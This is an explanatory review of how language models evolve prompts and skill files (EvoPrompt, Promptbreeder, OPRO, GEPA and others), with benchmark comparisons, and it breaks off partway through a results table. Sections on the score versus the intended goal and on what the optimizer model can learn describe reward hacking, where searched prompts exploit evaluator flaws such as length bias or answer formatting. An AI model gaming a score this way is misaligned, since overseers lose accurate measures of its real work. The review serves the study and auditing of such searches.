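# How language models evolve prompts, what the search optimises, and how to audit the result

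## What it means to evolve a prompt

Prompt evolution is a way to improve an AI system by rewriting its instructions without changing the model itself. The model is a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that deploy such models usually put a system prompt before every input to describe the task, the tone and the format of the answer. Engineers mostly write these prompts by hand and adjust them when something goes wrong. In prompt evolution, a language model writes the new versions, a program scores each one, the search keeps the better ones, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

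The vocabulary comes from evolutionary algorithms, which *Reflective Prompt* (Zhuravlev, Khairullin et al., 2025) describes as search methods that keep a population of candidate solutions and gradually improve it according to a fitness function. Here the candidates are prompts. Mutation changes one prompt to make another, and crossover combines two. Language models have two roles in the search. The executor model performs the task using the prompt, with its weights fixed, and the optimizer model reads the results and writes new prompts.

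### Changing the instructions and changing the weights

A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text it receives. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The system prompt is part of that text, so changing the prompt shifts the probabilities without changing the weights. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the distribution of outputs as q₀(y | p, x), where q₀ is the fixed model, x the input, y the output and p the prompt, which is the only part that prompt evolution varies.

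The wording of a prompt can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested one Google model, PaLM 2-L, on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. With no instruction, the model got 34.0% of them right. With "Let's think step by step." it got 71.8%, and with a line found by their automatic search, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", it got 80.2%. A wordier step-by-step instruction from an earlier search reached only 58.8%, so the exact wording mattered in a way few people would have guessed. PaLM 2-L was a raw pretrained model, and current chat models probably need such instructions less. These lines probably help because they get the model to write out its reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before it answers.

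In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes many attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Each scored attempt is called a rollout, and the method needs many of them. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gave its reinforcement-learning baseline, an algorithm called GRPO, 24,000 rollouts. Reinforcement learning produces new weights, which nobody can read in any ordinary sense, while prompt evolution produces a text file that an engineer can read, compare with last week's version and revert if it causes problems. Prompt evolution also works on models whose owners sell access but keep the weights private.

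Evolving a prompt can probably produce a narrower range of behaviour than training the weights can. Wahi points out that a standard language model gives every finite sequence of tokens some positive probability, so training does not create outputs that were impossible before. But training can make a behaviour common even if it was previously too improbable to appear in any realistic number of samples. A prompt has to work through whatever responses to text the weights already contain. Even so, adding one line to a prompt can change behaviour a great deal, though a long addition may do almost nothing.

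### The loop on a small example

*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a run small enough to follow from start to finish. The task was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which each answer is a whole number. The executor model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The optimizer model was larger, listed as GPT-5 in one table and GPT-5.1 in another.

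The search began from a seed prompt, which the paper describes as a single generic sentence. A seed can contain very little. The public code repository of GEPA, the search method used, has a tutorial for the same task in which the seed is "You are a helpful assistant. Answer the question." plus a line on how to format the answer. Each round then went as follows.

1. The executor model attempted a few past AIME problems under the current prompt.
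2. An evaluation program extracted each answer, compared it with the correct one and marked it right or wrong.
3. The optimizer model received the prompt, the problems, the executor's reasoning, its answers and the marks. It worked out what had gone wrong and wrote a revised prompt.
4. The executor model tried the same few problems under the revision. If the score rose, the program tested the revision on a larger set and added it to the pool of candidates. If not, the revision went no further.

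When the budget ran out, the program returned the candidate with the best average. This prompt was a list of six rules, which include briefly restating the problem, explicitly defining variables and constraints, and openly admitting when a line of reasoning fails, then restarting from the last correct point. On the 2025 exam, GPT-4.1-mini scored 46.67% with the seed prompt and 60.00% with the evolved one. The whole search cost $6.44, including $2.17 for the optimizer model. With the much weaker GPT-5-nano as optimizer, the score reached only 50.0%.

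A year's AIME has thirty questions, so the gain comes to four of them. The repository's own run of the task ended at 56.6%, one question fewer, so the last digits of these scores are not reliable. The sixth rule of the evolved prompt concerns only presentation. It requires the final answer to stand alone on the last line. An evaluation program that cannot find the answer will mark a correct solution wrong, so a rule like this can raise the score without improving any mathematics. The published figures do not separate the effect of better formatting from that of better mathematics.

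The repository also displays a second evolved AIME prompt, which looks nothing like the six rules. It is several pages long and includes advice on very specific problems, such as which numbers may fill the gaps in a sequence that begins 3, 4, 5 and ends 30, 40, 50. Such advice can help on the problems it came from and be useless on others. A careful search therefore divides its examples into three sets. The optimizer model writes prompts using attempts and feedback from the training set. Results on the validation set determine which prompts survive. The experimenters use the held-out set only to test the final result. In the AIME run, the search used exams from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 exam was the held-out set.

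The labels for data sets vary from paper to paper, which can mislead readers. *SkillOpt* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit only if it improves a "held-out validation score". If a set is used to accept or reject edits, whatever its name, the search will begin to fit its quirks after enough use, so the same set cannot also serve as the final test.

### The score and the intended goal

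Agrawal, Tan and colleagues give the objective in a general form that covers both prompts and weights. With the weights fixed and a single prompt to improve, it reduces to this:

```
p* = argmax over p of  E[ μ( Φ(x; p, θ), m ) ]
```

Φ(x; p, θ) is the system's output on task x under prompt p, with fixed weights θ. m is what the evaluator needs to grade the task, such as a correct answer, a set of software tests or a grading rubric. The function μ scores the output against m on a scale from 0 to 1. E is the average score over all the tasks the system might be given, and p* is the prompt with the highest average. No one can compute an average over every possible task, so a real search uses a finite sample and stops after a fixed number of rollouts.

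The people running the search want μ to be high because they take it as a sign of something else, such as sound mathematics or working software, but the formula has no term for that goal. Wahi writes J for the expected value of the intended goal and Ĵ for the expected score, the only one of the two that the search has access to.

Some gap between them is almost unavoidable. The AIME evaluator gives full marks to a right answer even if the reasoning is bad. In *Skill Issues* (2026), a paper on agents that build data pipelines, the score depends on how many validation checks a finished pipeline passes, so a fault that no check covers doesn't lower the score. Many tasks have no mechanical test, and the usual evaluator for those is an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs. A judge can follow a rubric about tone or clarity, but its verdict also depends on how it interprets the rubric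 and on its own biases. Judges do sometimes work well. Agrawal, Lee and colleagues used one to score computer-drawn pictures, and five human evaluators unanimously preferred the optimised pictures to the unoptimised ones for every subject tested.

Errors in the score are harmful when they favour some outputs over others. If an evaluator's only error is to add a tenth of a point to every score, the ranking of outputs is still right and the error doesn't affect the search. But if the evaluator gives longer answers higher scores and checks correctness only loosely, an instruction to elaborate will raise the score, and a search that tries enough instructions is likely to find it. The optimizer model doesn't need to understand the flaw, because the search keeps prompts that happen to exploit it.

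This is reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting its flaws instead of serving the intended goal. The clearest sign is a step at which Ĵ rises while J falls. Wahi adds that this sign misses some cases, since a prompt can also raise its score while the real quality of the work stays flat, or exploit a flaw from the first round. Detecting any of these takes a second measurement of quality that the search has not used, such as independently written tests or expert review, and that measurement will have flaws too. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reward hacking is an instance of this, because prompt evolution deliberately makes the score a target.

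### From token strings to skill files

Automatic prompt search has followed two approaches. In the first, an algorithm uses gradients, the derivatives used in ordinary training, to find tokens that would push the model towards a desired output. This requires access to the model's internals, and nothing in the method favours readable text. GCG, the best-known example, can produce strings that look random but still steer the model. In the second approach, a language model writes the prompts, so they read as prose. APE did this in 2022. OPRO (Yang et al., 2023) shows the optimiser model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. Also in 2023, EvoPrompt used a language model to carry out mutation and crossover, and Promptbreeder evolved the mutation instructions as well. *Evolutionary Computation in the Era of Large Language Model* (Wu, Wu et al., 2024) explains why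 evolutionary search and language models suit each other. Evolutionary search improves candidates over many rounds without access to weights, while a language model brings general knowledge and a command of text that older evolutionary methods lacked.

In 2025, GEPA gave the optimizer model full transcripts of the executor's attempts, along with written feedback such as error messages instead of a bare score. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues reported that across six tasks it beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That result did a lot to make prompt evolution look like a rival to reinforcement learning rather than just a convenience. According to its repository, GEPA now has more than fifty production uses, including at Shopify, Databricks and OpenAI, though this is the project's own count.

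In 2026 the same loop spread well beyond the system prompt. Many AI agents (models that act through tools, such as by editing and running code) now use skills, which are files of instructions that an agent opens when a task calls for them. Anthropic introduced the format, and according to *EvoSkill v2* (2026) other companies' coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, have adopted it. A skill is text, so a search can evolve it. Agrawal, Lee and colleagues evolved skills for work on Bleve, a software library for text search. With these skills, a coding agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 98.3% of tasks, up from 79.3%. They also let the search rewrite an entire agent, including its code. A ten-line program for solving ARC-AGI puzzles, which test abstract pattern-finding, grew to more than 300 lines, and its accuracy rose from 32.5% to 89.5%.

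Anyone who uses an evolved prompt has two questions to answer. The first is what the search optimised, since a higher score may reflect better work, a better fit to the evaluator's flaws, or some of each. The second is whether a person can check the prompt by reading it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) are hopeful. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, they argue that a strategy that reinforcement learning would hide in the weights must appear in an evolved prompt as words, which a reader can find and delete. Wahi is more guarded, accepting that the words can be inspected but cautioning that a reader who understands all of them may still fail to predict what the model will do.

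## How new prompts are written and selected

Methods of prompt evolution differ in how they choose parent prompts for the next round and what text they show the optimizer model. The text matters most to an auditor, because a model that has read the evaluator's comments can write a prompt to suit the evaluator, which a model that has read only other prompts can do only by chance.

### Crossover by continuing a list

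Classic evolutionary programs vary their candidates mechanically, by flipping a bit or by joining the first half of one string to the second half of another. Strings of ones and zeros survive this treatment, but two English instructions cut and joined at random points usually turn into nonsense. Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, gave the job to a language model. Their program picks a few parents from the population, writes them one below the other and passes the list to the model. The model continues the list with more items of the same sort, and the program takes the new lines as children:

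```
children = extract( LLM( parent 1 / parent 2 / ... / parent k ) )
```

The model writes new prompts through few-shot prompting, in which it picks up a pattern from a handful of examples in its input. The examples are existing prompts, called parents, and the model doesn't need to be told what they are for. In the basic version, the program picks parents at random from the current population, adds the new prompts to it, and then keeps the best-scoring prompts to return the population to its previous size. The scores are never included in the model's input and only determine which prompts remain available as parents.

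Meyerson and colleagues tested whether listing parents in a prompt works as crossover, using six-digit binary strings and a small open model. As the number of parents grew, the share of valid children approached 100%. The number of new strings peaked at four parents, and with five the model more often copied one of them. Children also resembled their parents, as evolution requires. Parents close to all ones produced children much closer to all ones than to all zeros. The language model evolved a string of ten ones in 16 of 20 runs, while ordinary mechanical crossover did so in all 20. The method therefore has no advantage where a simple operator already works, but it is useful for text, where nobody knows how to write a sensible mechanical operator.

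In a harder test, Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to evolve formulas to fit a data set. The formulas stayed short even though the score did not reward brevity. They attribute this partly to a 500-token limit on the text the model could process, since formulas too long to fit could not be used to produce new ones. They also think the model tends towards the compact formulas that people write. The procedure favoured a property that was not part of the score, and the same can happen with prompts.

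### EvoPrompt and selection by score

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has the optimizer model, GPT-3.5, follow written steps for crossover and mutation, with one worked example. The population holds ten prompts, some written by people and some generated as variations.

In the genetic version, the program draws two parents by roulette wheel, which means that a prompt's chance of selection is its share of the total score:

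```
P(prompt i is a parent) = s_i / (s_1 + s_2 + ... + s_N)
```

The optimizer model combines two parent prompts into one and then mutates the result. Once there are N children, the program pools them with the N existing prompts and keeps the best N.

A roulette wheel barely distinguishes between prompts with similar scores. If nine prompts score 0.70 and a tenth scores 0.80, the best one has an 11% chance of selection on each draw, compared with 10% if the draw ignored scores. Most of the pressure towards higher scores must therefore come from keeping only the best N prompts. This fits the paper's own comparison, in which replacing the wheel with random selection lowered accuracy on a five-grade film-review task from 49.9% to 48.7% and made almost no difference on a sentence-simplification task. ReflectivePrompt, a method by Zhuravlev and colleagues that builds on the same scheme, favours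 higher scores more strongly when choosing survivors. It passes the scores through a softmax with temperature 0.1, which makes a prompt's weight grow exponentially with its score. In the example above, the best prompt would have 2.7 times the weight of each rival. ReflectivePrompt also puts the best prompt found so far back into the population before each round, in case an unlucky draw has removed it.

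The second version of EvoPrompt imitates differential evolution, an algorithm for lists of numbers. The original takes two candidates b and c, scales the difference between them by a factor F and adds it to a third candidate a:

```
y = a + F × (b − c)
```

Subtraction has no obvious meaning for sentences, so the optimizer model follows a verbal equivalent:

1. Compare two randomly chosen prompts and find the parts where they differ.
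2. Mutate only those parts.
3. Work the mutated parts into the best prompt in the current population.
4. Cross the result with a base prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than the base prompt, it takes its place.

The idea is that whatever two surviving prompts have in common probably helps, so the search should change only the parts that differ. On a task of labelling sentences as subjective or objective, accuracy was 75.6% with this restriction and 69.9% when the model could mutate everything. On sentence simplification, removing the restriction lowered the score by half a point, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

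Neither version shows the optimizer model any task examples, answers or scores. The prompts can therefore drift away from the task, and selection won't correct the drift as long as scores stay high. In the TREC benchmark, the task is to sort questions into six types, such as questions about a person or a place. The winning prompt was an instruction to answer the questions "in a way that is understandable for non-native English speakers". It scored 68.0%, against 50.6% for a plain human-written instruction that described the task correctly. The executor model probably inferred the task from the solved examples it also received, one for each question type. Zhuravlev and colleagues observed more generally that large models can score decently with prompts that are partly or wholly irrelevant to the task. Their remedy is to include a short task description whenever the optimizer model performs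 crossover or mutation.

Writing and scoring prompts takes many calls to a model. With N prompts, T rounds and a scoring set D, Guo and colleagues count N × T × (1 + |D|) requests, since each new prompt takes one request to write and |D| to score. For classification, they used ten prompts, ten rounds and 200 examples, which comes to 20,100 requests, all but 100 of them for scoring.

### Promptbreeder and the evolution of mutation instructions

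EvoPrompt's instructions for mutation stay the same throughout the search. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let the search change those too. Each member of their population contains two task prompts, which the executor model uses one after the other, and a mutation prompt, which says how to rewrite them. A simple mutation prompt is "Make a variant of the prompt." With + for joining two texts, the two levels of change are:

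```
P' = LLM(M + P)     a mutation prompt M rewrites a task prompt P
M' = LLM(H + M)     a fixed instruction H rewrites the mutation prompt
```

Selection works by tournament. The program draws two members of the population, scores them on a random batch of 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. A typical run has 50 members and lasts 20 to 30 generations. The program does not score mutation prompts separately. A mutation prompt spreads when the task prompts paired with it win, so a poor one can survive for a while beside a good task prompt.

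A batch of 100 questions also measures accuracy only roughly. If two prompts have true accuracies of 82% and 80%, and each is tested on its own random batch, the better one wins only about 64% of the time. Better prompts still tend to spread over many tournaments, but the survival of a particular prompt or sentence is weak evidence that it helps.

Each mutation uses one of nine operators, picked at random, which differ in what the model reads. One ignores the existing prompts, asks for "A list of 100 hints:" about the problem and keeps the first hint. Others list the current population, leaving out near-duplicates, and ask for another entry. Another lists past champions in order of appearance, in the hope that the model will extend the trend. A further operator gives the model a correct worked solution and asks what instruction could have led to it. Fernando and colleagues call this operator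 Lamarckian, after the biologist who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire in life. Of these operators, only the Lamarckian one shows the optimizer model any of the executor model's work, and it uses only solutions that reached the right answer.

Fernando and colleagues left scores out of the population list because, in early trials, the model did not seem to understand the numbers and produced copies of existing entries. A later operator conveys the ranking through position instead. It lists the prompts from worst to best but tells the model that they run from best to worst. This false label was used because the model tended to copy whatever came last, and the label made its output more varied. OPRO, from the same month, includes each prompt's score in the optimizer model's input, so the two groups drew opposite conclusions about whether models of that generation could use the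 numbers. Models have improved a great deal since then, and later methods generally show the scores.

In Fernando and colleagues' ablations, removing any of the self-referential parts, such as the evolution of mutation prompts, nearly always lowered performance. The largest benefit, though, came from having the model re-describe the task before evolution began. The search also found prompts that no analysis of errors would suggest. Its best prompt for GSM8K without worked examples was essentially the single word "SOLUTION", which scored 83.9% on PaLM 2-L, higher than OPRO's prompt telling the model to take a deep breath.

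### GEPA's algorithm

EvoPrompt gives the optimizer model other prompts to read, while GEPA gives it transcripts and written feedback. ReflectivePrompt falls between the two. Before each crossover, its optimizer model writes hints based on a pair of parents with different scores, and it also keeps a running set of longer-term hints. But those hints come from comparing prompts and their scores.

GEPA works on systems with one prompt or several. A program for answering research questions may use one prompt to write search queries, another to summarise the retrieved articles and a third to write the answer. Agrawal and colleagues call each of these a module.

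1. **Split the examples.** The program divides its examples into a feedback set and a selection set, which correspond to the training and validation sets of the AIME run.
2. **Score the seed.** The original system runs on every example in the selection set and becomes the first candidate in the pool.
3. **Pick a parent.** Pareto selection, described below, chooses one candidate from the pool.
4. **Pick a module.** The program takes the modules in rotation, so that each prompt gets its turn.
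5. **Run a minibatch.** The parent attempts a few examples from the feedback set, three in the published experiments, and the program saves the full transcripts.
6. **Collect feedback.** A feedback function returns a number and a piece of text for each attempt.
7. **Reflect and rewrite.** The optimizer model reads the current prompt, the transcripts, the scores and the feedback text, diagnoses the failures and writes a new prompt for the chosen module.
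8. **Test against the parent.** The revised system attempts the same three examples. Unless its average beats the parent's, the program discards it.
9. **Evaluate in full.** A revision that passes runs on the whole selection set and joins the pool, with a note of its parent.
10. **Stop and choose.** When the budget of rollouts runs out, the program returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

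The feedback function in step 6 is an extension of the score μ. Most evaluators produce useful text on the way to their number and then throw it away. GEPA keeps it:

```
μ(output, m)    →  number
μ_f(output, m)  →  (number, text)
```

In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the feedback depended on the benchmark. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, it listed the relevant articles the system had not yet found. For IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact constraints such as using a word at least three times, it listed which constraints the answer had met and which it had broken. For PUPA, where a trusted model has to get help from an untrusted one without revealing personal details, it gave separate scores for answer quality and for leakage of private information. If human graders have explained their marks, those explanations can also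 be used as feedback.

The instructions for step 7 tell the optimizer model to work out a detailed description of the task, and to "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the new prompt, because the executor model may not have access to it later. The optimizer model is also told to include any general strategy that worked. This is why GEPA's prompts tend to mix sound general advice with details from particular problems, such as the number-sequence advice in the long AIME prompt. An evolved HotpotQA prompt gives "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as an example search query, presumably taken from a question in the feedback set.

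Step 8 takes little compute, but it is a very noisy filter. Suppose the evaluator marks answers only right or wrong, and each answer is right with probability one half, independently of the others. A revision that changes nothing would then beat its parent on three examples about 34% of the time. A revision that raised true accuracy from 50% to 60% would pass about 44% of the time. If the parent gets all three right, no revision can pass, however good it is. Real answers to the same question are correlated, so the true rates will differ, but passing this test is by itself only weak evidence that a revision is better than its parent.

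The filter exists because full evaluation takes many runs of the system. For HotpotQA, the feedback set had 150 examples and the selection set 300. A rejected revision takes six runs, three for the parent and three for the child, while an accepted one takes 306 because it is also run on the whole selection set. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, as executor, the whole search used 6,871 runs, enough for about twenty accepted revisions. A GEPA search therefore examines fewer candidates than EvoPrompt, which scores a hundred, but unlike EvoPrompt it writes each one with some care and for a particular reason.

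### Pareto selection

Agrawal and colleagues found that greedy selection, which always picks the prompt with the highest average as the parent, tends to get stuck. The search finds one good strategy and uses up the budget on repeated attempts to refine it, without developing an alternative. Pareto selection keeps prompts that are best at something, even when their averages are poor.

Take three prompts with these scores on four tasks from the selection set:

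| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.650 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.525 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.575 |

The program first finds the best score on each task and lists every prompt that reaches it. Prompt A leads on tasks 1 and 3, A and C tie for the best score on task 2, and B leads on task 4, so all three are still candidates at this stage.

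Next it removes dominated prompts. One prompt dominates another if it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A dominates C because it scores the same on task 2 and higher on the other three, so C is removed. A does not dominate B, because B scores far better on task 4.

Finally, the program counts the tasks on which each remaining prompt has the best score and picks a parent at random, with probability proportional to that count. A has three such tasks and B has one, so A becomes the parent with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4.

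Greedy search would take A every time. Beam search keeps a fixed number of prompts with the highest averages. With two places, it would do no better here, because it would keep A and C and discard B. C has a better average than B, but A does at least as well as C on every task. B contains some instruction that works on task 4, and a search that discards B has to find that instruction again.

Suppose a later revision of A adds the missing skill and scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, an average of 0.825. It dominates both A and B, so it becomes the only possible parent until another prompt beats it on at least one task. Pareto selection therefore keeps several parents while prompts have different strengths, and narrows to one when a single prompt combines those strengths.

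The method distinguishes less between prompts when every answer is either right or wrong. All the prompts that solve a problem tie for the best score on it, and when no prompt solves a problem, they all tie at zero. A prompt's weight in the draw is therefore the number of problems it solves plus the number that no prompt solves. Suppose the selection set has 45 competition problems. Prompt A solves 24, prompt B solves 15, including one that A misses, and neither solves the other 20. The weights are 44 and 35, so A becomes the parent 56% of the time. This is similar to EvoPrompt's roulette wheel, except that it excludes dominated prompts. A single lucky answer is enough to keep an otherwise weak prompt in the draw.

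Agrawal and colleagues compared the selection rules on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. Pareto selection improved on the seed prompt by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for greedy selection and 5.1 for beam search with a width of four. On IFBench, greedy selection ended more than six points below the seed prompt. These results are decent evidence for Pareto selection, though they come from one small model and from GEPA's own developers.

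### Merge and the final choice

GEPA's form of crossover, which the paper calls merge, copies whole module prompts from two candidates into one system, with no writing by a language model. For example, a system might have one module that rewrites the user's query and another that rewrites the reply. If one line of descent has improved the query prompt and left the reply prompt unchanged, and a second line has done the reverse, merge takes the improved prompt from each.

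The program tries to merge two candidates only if they share an ancestor, neither descends from the other, and the ancestor's average score is no higher than either of theirs. One candidate must also have changed at least one module that the other left alone. For each such module, merge takes the changed version. If both candidates have changed a module in different ways, it takes the version from the candidate with the higher score. The published runs allowed at most five merges each.

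Merge has no effect on a system with a single prompt, because there is nothing to recombine, and GEPA's scores on the two single-prompt mathematics benchmarks were identical with and without it. On the other benchmarks, it helped GPT-4.1 mini slightly and hurt Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues suspect the results differed because they used the same settings for both models when each needed to merge at a different time, but they have not tested this.

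The final prompt is chosen by its average score, not by the Pareto rule, so a prompt that did very well on a few examples and poorly on the rest serves only as a source of ideas. Picking the highest of many noisy averages also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. With 300 right-or-wrong examples and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error of a measured average is about 2.8 percentage points. The top scorer among twenty equally good prompts will therefore look better than it is, and testing it on the held-out set corrects for this.

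### What the optimizer model can learn about the score

A score can affect the next prompt by determining which texts are kept or by being included in the optimizer model's input.

| Method | What the optimizer model reads | How the score affects the next prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Language model crossover | A few parent texts | Survival only |
| EvoPrompt | Two to four prompts and a worked example of the operation | Choice of parents and survival |
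| Promptbreeder | Depends on the operator: a mutation prompt, other prompts, past winners or a correct solution | Survival, and sometimes the order of a list |
| OPRO | Earlier prompts with their scores | Survival, and numbers in the input |
| ReflectivePrompt | Parent prompts, hints and a short task description | Choice of parents, survival and hints drawn from the comparison |
| GEPA | The current prompt, transcripts, scores and the evaluator's comments | Survival, and numbers with reasons in the input |

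EvoPrompt can exploit the evaluator that gives too much credit to long answers only if some rewording happens to ask for more detail, and those words may look like an accident of phrasing. OPRO's model could infer that prompts asking for detail score higher, but only from a list of numbers. GEPA's model might read in the feedback text that three answers in a row lost marks for being too brief. It can then write "give long, detailed answers" at the first attempt, which would be a reasonable response to the feedback whether the marks reflected a real fault or a bias in the evaluator.

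How much the optimizer model can learn depends on the person who writes the feedback function. A list of missing articles mostly provides facts about the task. A breakdown of the score into parts, as in PUPA, also shows how the evaluator calculates the score and where points are easiest to gain. Fuller feedback speeds up the search for both genuine improvements and exploits, and I know of no way to write feedback that helps with only one.

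The selection set limits some of this. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the optimizer model could not read the selection examples, and only the scores on them affected the search. If one answer in the feedback set is wrong and the optimizer model writes a rule to match it, the rule will not raise the selection score and may lower it. But a flaw in the scoring method affects both sets. The minibatch test, the full evaluation and the final choice all use the same score, so a prompt that exploits a general flaw passes all three. Adding examples makes the score more precise but does not correct the flaw.

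GEPA leaves a better record than the older methods. Each candidate has a known parent, and a developer who saves the minibatches can look up which three transcripts and which comments led to a given sentence. In EvoPrompt, the only explanation for a phrase may be that the prompts containing it survived.

### Restricted edits, cheaper scoring and changing weights

Later variants change different parts of this loop. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (Hazman, Pham and colleagues, 2025) restricts how the search can change a prompt. It focuses on small models, which often damage a long prompt when they rewrite the whole thing. The method starts with a prompt written by a person and divides it into six sections: persona, task, output format, worked examples, background context and an instruction to reason step by step.

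The search evolves a short program of edits to those sections. A formal grammar, a set of rules like those that define a programming language, determines which programs are possible. The edits include swapping, removing, restoring and duplicating pieces of text, replacing words with synonyms, and asking a language model to paraphrase or summarise a piece. Each edit can apply to a word, a phrase or a sentence. The grammar also lets the search drop some sections completely and choose which worked examples to show and in what order, but it doesn't let the language model rewrite the examples.

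After the evolutionary phase, a local search makes small changes to the best program's settings. A surrogate model, which predicts a prompt's score with little compute, screens these changes so that only a few promising or informative ones need a real evaluation. Hazman and colleagues report that the method beat three others, including OPRO, with three fairly small models on four specialised tasks.

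This restriction helps auditors. The final prompt is a human text plus a list of edits that anyone can replay, and the optimizer model never reads transcripts or feedback, so it has no direct way to learn how the evaluator works. It also can't learn about the task, so the edits mostly rearrange, trim or rephrase the existing text, whereas GEPA can add a fact that the original author left out. The result may still be hard to read, because one of the edits removes common words such as "the" and "of".

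Other work tries to reduce the computation needed for scoring. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA uses most of its model runs to score prompts on the selection set, and they propose using a smaller set or a changing subset of it. AdaGEPA, a later variant, combines validation that needs less computation with adaptive feedback. Scoring on fewer examples makes each score less reliable. Cutting 300 examples to 50 raises the typical chance error in an accuracy of 60% from 2.8 points to 6.9, which makes it more likely that a prompt is selected by luck. A small selection set also covers fewer kinds of case, so a prompt that fails on a rare one is more likely to be selected.

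E-SPL drops the assumption that the executor model stays fixed. It evolves system prompts while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so what the system learns can end up in the prompt or the weights. This complicates selection, because early scores were measured with earlier weights, and a prompt that scored poorly then might do well with the current ones. It also weakens the main argument for auditing by reading the prompt, which is that any difference between the system before and after the search must come from the prompt if the weights are fixed. If the weights change too, an auditor can read the whole prompt and still not know what the training put into them.

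## Whether the gains hold on new tasks and models

A search returns the prompt that scored best on the examples it was given, and that prompt usually scores lower on new ones. The size of the drop depends on how many examples the search had, how many prompts it compared and how closely the new examples resemble the old ones. We start with GEPA's published results because many later studies try to reproduce or improve on them.

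### GEPA on six benchmarks

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on HotpotQA, IFBench, PUPA, AIME and two other benchmarks. In HoVer, a system must find all the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. LiveBench-Math is a regularly updated set of mathematics questions. The held-out sets ranged from 300 examples for HotpotQA and HoVer down to 30 for AIME, where the system attempted each question five times. With Qwen3 8B as the executor model, the held-out scores were:

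| Benchmark | Seed prompt | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | GEPA | GEPA with merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 86.26 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 28.23 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 52.40 |

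GEPA raised the average by 9.62 points using 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per benchmark, while GRPO raised it by 3.68 using 24,000 on each. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the executor model, GEPA's average gain was 12.19 points, or 13.33 with merge. The search never used the held-out examples, so these gains are decent evidence that evolved prompts can help on new examples of the same task.

HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system searches Wikipedia more than once, account for nearly two thirds of GEPA's gain on Qwen3 8B. The HotpotQA seed prompt for the second search was a single line instructing the model to produce a query from the question and a summary. It didn't include an instruction to look for whatever the first search had missed. GEPA's prompt includes this advice in detail, and it applies to almost any question that needs a second search. An engineer who understood the system would probably have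 written it too, so the size of the gain depends partly on how sparse the seed prompt was.

IFBench is a harder test of generalisation because its held-out questions use 58 constraints that were unavailable to the search. GEPA gained 1.71 points there on Qwen3 8B and 4.93 on GPT-4.1 Mini, its smallest gain on each model. With merge, the Qwen3 8B score fell to 28.23, below the seed prompt's 36.90. To be chosen, the merged system must have scored at least as well as the seed on the familiar constraints, so the search could not have revealed this drop.

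On AIME-2025, reinforcement learning scored 38% and GEPA scored 32%. The test has only thirty questions, so the gap is fewer than two questions. That is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is better for competition mathematics, and GEPA's 4.67-point gain over the seed prompt is no stronger as evidence that GEPA helps.

The comparison also depends on the quality of the reinforcement-learning runs. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. It needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, but it may learn less. In an appendix, they repeat the comparison with full fine-tuning and report a similar gap, though only on a simplified version of HoVer. They chose the training settings by trying several values by hand, and their tables give one score per method with no range across repeated runs.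 GEPA clearly did better than this GRPO set-up on most of these tasks with far fewer rollouts, but better-tuned GRPO training might have closed some of the gap.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared each method's best validation score with its held-out score. The gap was smaller for GEPA than for MIPROv2, which chooses instructions and worked examples together. Earlier work had found that worked examples carried over to new data better than instructions did. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that this has changed because newer models follow instructions more reliably.

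### Two newer reasoning models

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA and SkillOpt on two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, which both reason before answering. SkillOpt evolves a skill file through small edits. The team ran the two models on their own Apple computers and used Claude Opus 4.8 as the optimizer model. Both searches started from one-line instructions. The team also tested a prompt that a person wrote following standard practice.

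The held-out sets were 500 HotpotQA questions, scored by word overlap with the reference answer, and 250 competition problems from MATH-500, scored by exact match. The last three columns show the change in points from the one-line prompt.

| Benchmark and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
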